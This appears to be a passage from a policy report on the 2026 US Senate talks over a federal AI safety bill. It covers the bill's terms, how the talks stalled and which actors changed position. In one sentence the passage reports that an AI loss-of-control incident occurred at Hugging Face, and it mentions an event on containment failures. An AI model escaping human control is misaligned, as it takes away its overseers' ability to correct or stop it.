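The letter was aimed at a bill that had no public text or formal sponsors yet. The main negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on Cruz's committee, also contributed. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) set out most of the terms under discussion on 11 September, relying on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. A report that Ya Libnan carried four days later is the source for the provision letting the commerce secretary ask for proof.

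| Subject | Terms under discussion |
|---|---|
| Models covered | Those with the most advanced capabilities |
| Developers' duty | A "duty of care" to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks |
| Enforcement | The commerce secretary could ask for proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps |
| Releases | The government could block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court |
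| State laws | States could not enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as a person using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons |

KFGO's *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill* (2026) adds that developers would have to assess and report serious risks. The duty of care resembles the "reasonable care" in California's vetoed SB 1047, and the power to block a release goes beyond current California law. Asking developers for proof also shifts the burden toward them, as safety-focused groups have wanted since the first arguments over superintelligence. The extent of that shift depended on how much power the government would have when a company went to court, which negotiators had not settled.

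The senators described their aims more narrowly than the aides did. Cruz wrote that he wanted to "address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Cantwell wanted national laboratories to test whether models could help with those weapons or with sophisticated cyberattacks, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. None of them mentioned loss of control in these statements, although Coxon and Amodei had warned about it and it had happened at Hugging Face. A law written for misuse could still address some of that risk, because a test of whether a model can help a criminal hack a company also measures whether the model could do it alone.

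The draft met the letter's conditions only in part. It would have given government power over releases, but it relied on a duty of care, which leaves developers to decide how to be careful. The signatories wanted officials to write the standards. The draft would also have overridden state laws on some of the risks that California, New York and Illinois had legislated on. The groups most in favour of a federal safety law therefore set conditions instead of endorsing the draft, and no think tank appears to have backed it outright, so the negotiators had no prominent coalition to defend the compromise.

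The talks lost momentum within three weeks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go, but still called it the most likely vehicle for action that year. The House had only one more week in session before the elections, and by 16 September Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*) considered the chance of passing anything before the elections essentially gone. On 29 September they doubted that the senators could even introduce a bill by voting day (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

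Two other senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, were competing for the same floor time. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that they were pressing leaders for a vote on their own AI bill.

The negotiators' draft has not become law, and any bill that Congress leaves unfinished will lapse in early January. The three bills now before Congress would still let the government block unsafe models, and they would leave stronger state laws in place. Democrats will have less reason to trade those laws away once they control both chambers.

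### Who changed position after 2023

| | Earlier position | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ted Cruz | Attacked RAND's role in Biden's order (2024); proposed a five-year pause on state AI laws (2025) | Negotiated federal rules on catastrophic risk |
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047 (2024) | Altman supported a slowdown, and the company asked for federal rules |
| Institute for Family Studies | Opposed broad preemption, mainly on behalf of families (2025) | Called existential risk plausible |
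| CSIS | Published an article dismissing existential risk | Hosted an event on containment failures |
| Richard Blumenthal | Wanted licences for developers of advanced AI (2023) | Pressed for a vote on a bill with Hawley |
| Cato Institute | Light-touch principles (2023) | The same principles |

Cruz made the most important shift, though it is smaller than it looks. In 2026 he still wanted a federal override of state laws, as he had in 2025, but he was now willing to discuss federal duties for developers in return, at least for biological and nuclear risks.

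The CSIS entry is weaker evidence, since a think tank can host an event without agreeing with the speakers. Still, the event's tone contrasts strikingly with that of an earlier CSIS paper. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, evidently written in about 2023, declared that people who warned of an existential threat were simply wrong and asked only why they did it. It argued that earlier predictions of catastrophe, from the population bomb to peak oil, had come to nothing. That record is a good reason for doubt, but it can't show that every later warning is false. The paper also contrasted a forecast that a pandemic would kill tens of millions with Covid's seven million recorded deaths, which was a poor example because the World Health Organization had estimated about 15 million excess deaths in the first two years alone.

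Musk had already supported a slowdown in 2023, when he signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause. Free-market groups changed their views on the danger of AI the least, but not all of them oppose regulation. The institute where Harper and Pethokoukis work published an article this year calling mandatory transparency "the right starting point".

The disagreement over whether AI is dangerous is now mainly within the parties. Among Republicans, Hawley wanted a vote on an AI bill and Cruz was negotiating another, while Trump called the danger a hoax and Guthrie feared that a law would hold the country back. Steve Bannon shared a stage with Sanders the day after Trump's posts. Democrats are more united on the need for a law but disagree on what it should do. Casar and Sanders want a pause, while Klobuchar wants testing and a duty of care. Party control still determines much of what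 can pass. Guthrie's committee would have had to approve a Senate bill this year, and Trump can veto any bill the new Congress sends him.
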